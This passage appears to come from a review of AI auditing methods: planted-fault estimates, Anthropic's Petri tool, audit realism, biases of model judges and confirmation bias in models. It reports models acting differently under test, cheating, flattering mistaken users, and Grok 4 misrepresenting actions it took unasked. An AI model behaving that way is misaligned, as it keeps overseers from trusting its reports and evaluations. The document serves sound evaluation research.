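| Familiar | 27 | 60% | 45 | 18 |
| Unfamiliar | 3 | 10% | 30 | 27 |
| Total | 30 | | 75 | 45 |

The testers have found 30 real faults and 12 of the 20 planted ones, so they estimate that 20 real faults remain. In fact 45 remain, and more than half of them are of a kind that nobody planted.

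An auditor's estimate of how many faults she has missed depends heavily on which faults were planted to test her. Using AuditBench's detection rates, an auditor who has found 30 real faults would estimate that she has missed about 28 if she tested herself on the easiest group of models, and about 105 if she used the hardest. Nobody knows which group better resembles a real model whose faults developed by accident, and Anthropic warns that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative. An organiser can reduce the problem by planting copies of failures that surprised people in the past, such as the web search that was really a calculation, and by choosing testers who haven't heard of them.

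### Petri and the problem of realistic tests

Petri, a free auditing program that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the search for bad behaviour. A person supplies a short description of a situation, called a *seed*. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools in a long conversation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the result. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* includes more than 170 seeds, so one person can try many situations without writing every message.

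Petri still mainly tests for the behaviors its seeds direct it to examine. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of conversations from Petri's original version, which used 106 seeds. The agent's success rate fell slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%. With the summaries, it discovered that a model deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model roughly one-third as often, and half of those runs tested ideas taken from Petri. An automated audit can therefore change what the next investigator expects to find.

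Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the collection to 181 seeds and tried to make the conversations look less like tests. A filter checks each message from the auditor and triggers a rewrite of any that seem implausible. The filter and better-written seeds together reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The changes also made some models appear to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. But when Anthropic read the conversations, it found that some models had overlooked the opportunity to misbehave because it was now less obvious.

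In that version's results, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 behaved best overall, while Grok 4 stood out for taking unrequested actions and then misrepresenting them. Such scores can rank models, but they aren't failure rates. Anthropic notes that their absolute size depends on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could provoke each behaviour.

According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, version 3.0 of Petri lets users adapt the auditor and the tested model separately, and can pass a behaviour to another program, Bloom, for closer study. An add-on called Dish runs the test inside the real software a coding agent uses. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will regard its results as neutral.

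To measure how realistic an audit is, researchers show a model one audit and one real conversation and ask which is real. If the two are indistinguishable, the model will pick the audit half the time. Anthropic found that giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests for cheating. This did not significantly change how often the models cheated.

*Improving audit realism with inference time compute* (2026) describes a method in which the tested model criticises the auditor's messages and chooses the most realistic version. This tripled the share of conversations judged realistic for three of four models, but the share stayed below 50%. With the more realistic messages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 behaved slightly worse and GPT-5.5 slightly better, so an unrealistic test doesn't always make a model look better than it is. The method uses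 far more computing than an ordinary audit. Using a similar amount for longer audits found more bad behaviour but produced less realistic conversations.

### Can models replace human raters?

A model can grade thousands of answers for the price of a few human judgements, and the auditing tool Petri depends on this. But replacing human raters with models can exchange one set of biases for another, and adding more copies of the same judge doesn't reduce those biases, because every copy shares them.

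Researchers usually detect these biases by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 kinds of bias. To test for two of them, researchers might add an invented book reference to a wrong answer, or tell the judge that 90% of people prefer it. If the verdict changes, the judge is responding to authority or popularity rather than to the answer itself.

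In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 16 models, now several generations old, judge one another's answers to 50 questions. About 40% of comparisons showed some sign of bias, such as choosing whichever answer came first or preferring the judge's own. Some of this was chance, because a judge that picked at random would choose the first answer in both orders a quarter of the time.

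In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) looked for biases that nobody had listed. They had a model rewrite wrong answers to include features that might mislead a judge, then examined the judge's explanations of its mistakes to find more such features. They found between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small models, including a preference for novelty. On average, the misleading features raised the judges' error rate from about 42% to 49%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

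Some of these biases may not be real. Lai and colleagues accepted a bias if it raised the error rate on a test set by any amount, so a feature with no true effect could pass by chance. They also used the method to build a harder test, on which four of five powerful models did no better than guessing. Because they designed this test to mislead judges, it doesn't show how often judges err in ordinary use.

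Several remedies for human bias also work on model judges. An evaluator can hide the models' names, show each pair of answers in both orders and count only consistent verdicts, and avoid using a model to judge its own answers. For Petri, *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* compared model judges' scores with human scores. It then had the judges score one quality at a time and used the two models that agreed best with people.

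An evaluator can also use a sample graded by experts to correct a biased total. Suppose experts find that a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and the judge accepts 70% of a model's answers overall. If *g* is the true share of good answers, then 0.9*g* + 0.3(1 − *g*) = 0.7, so *g* is about 67%. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the sample. On the Remote Labor Index, AI judges overrated two models by different amounts, so experts may have to grade a sample from every model.

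### Do models look for evidence against their own ideas?

An automated auditor also has to decide what to test next. In *Failing to Falsify* (April 2026), Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues gave models a version of Wason's number puzzle. Each model saw a triple such as 79, 43, 31, which fits several rules, including "all prime" and "never increasing". On each of up to 45 turns, the model guessed the rule, proposed a new triple and learned whether that triple fitted the true rule.

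The researchers tested 11 model set-ups, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they ran both with and without written reasoning. In every set-up, the model proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that broke it, with 0.14 to 0.72 non-fitting triples for each fitting one. The ratio was 1.79 for the six students who solved Wason's puzzle with the first rule they announced. Depending on the set-up, the models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games.

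The researchers then tried two prompts based on experiments with people. One told the model to pick a property of its last triple and construct an opposite. The other had it look for two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for those that don't. The published results give these averages:

| Set-ups | Ordinary prompt | Opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with written reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
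| Five without | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's main result, a rise from 42% to 56%, matches the average for the models that reasoned in writing. The prompts helped the other models much less, and looking for two rules seems to have made them worse. The Qwen3 models succeeded more often with written reasoning even though a smaller share of the triples they tried could have disproved their guess, so confirmation bias was not the only thing limiting their success. Most of the hidden rules were also broad, as in Wason's original task, and positive tests are least useful when the rule is broad.

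Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on tests the models had produced with the opposites prompt, so that they would behave this way without the prompt. They then gave the models hard mathematics problems, allowing up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. The trained version of the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, eventually solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, compared with 33% for the original. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the figures were 80% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

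The opposites prompt would be easy to try on auditing agents that fixate on an early idea. They may gain less from it than the models did on the puzzle, where every test got a clear yes or no. An auditor who suspects that a model is too agreeable, by contrast, has to judge after each reply whether the model should have agreed with the user.
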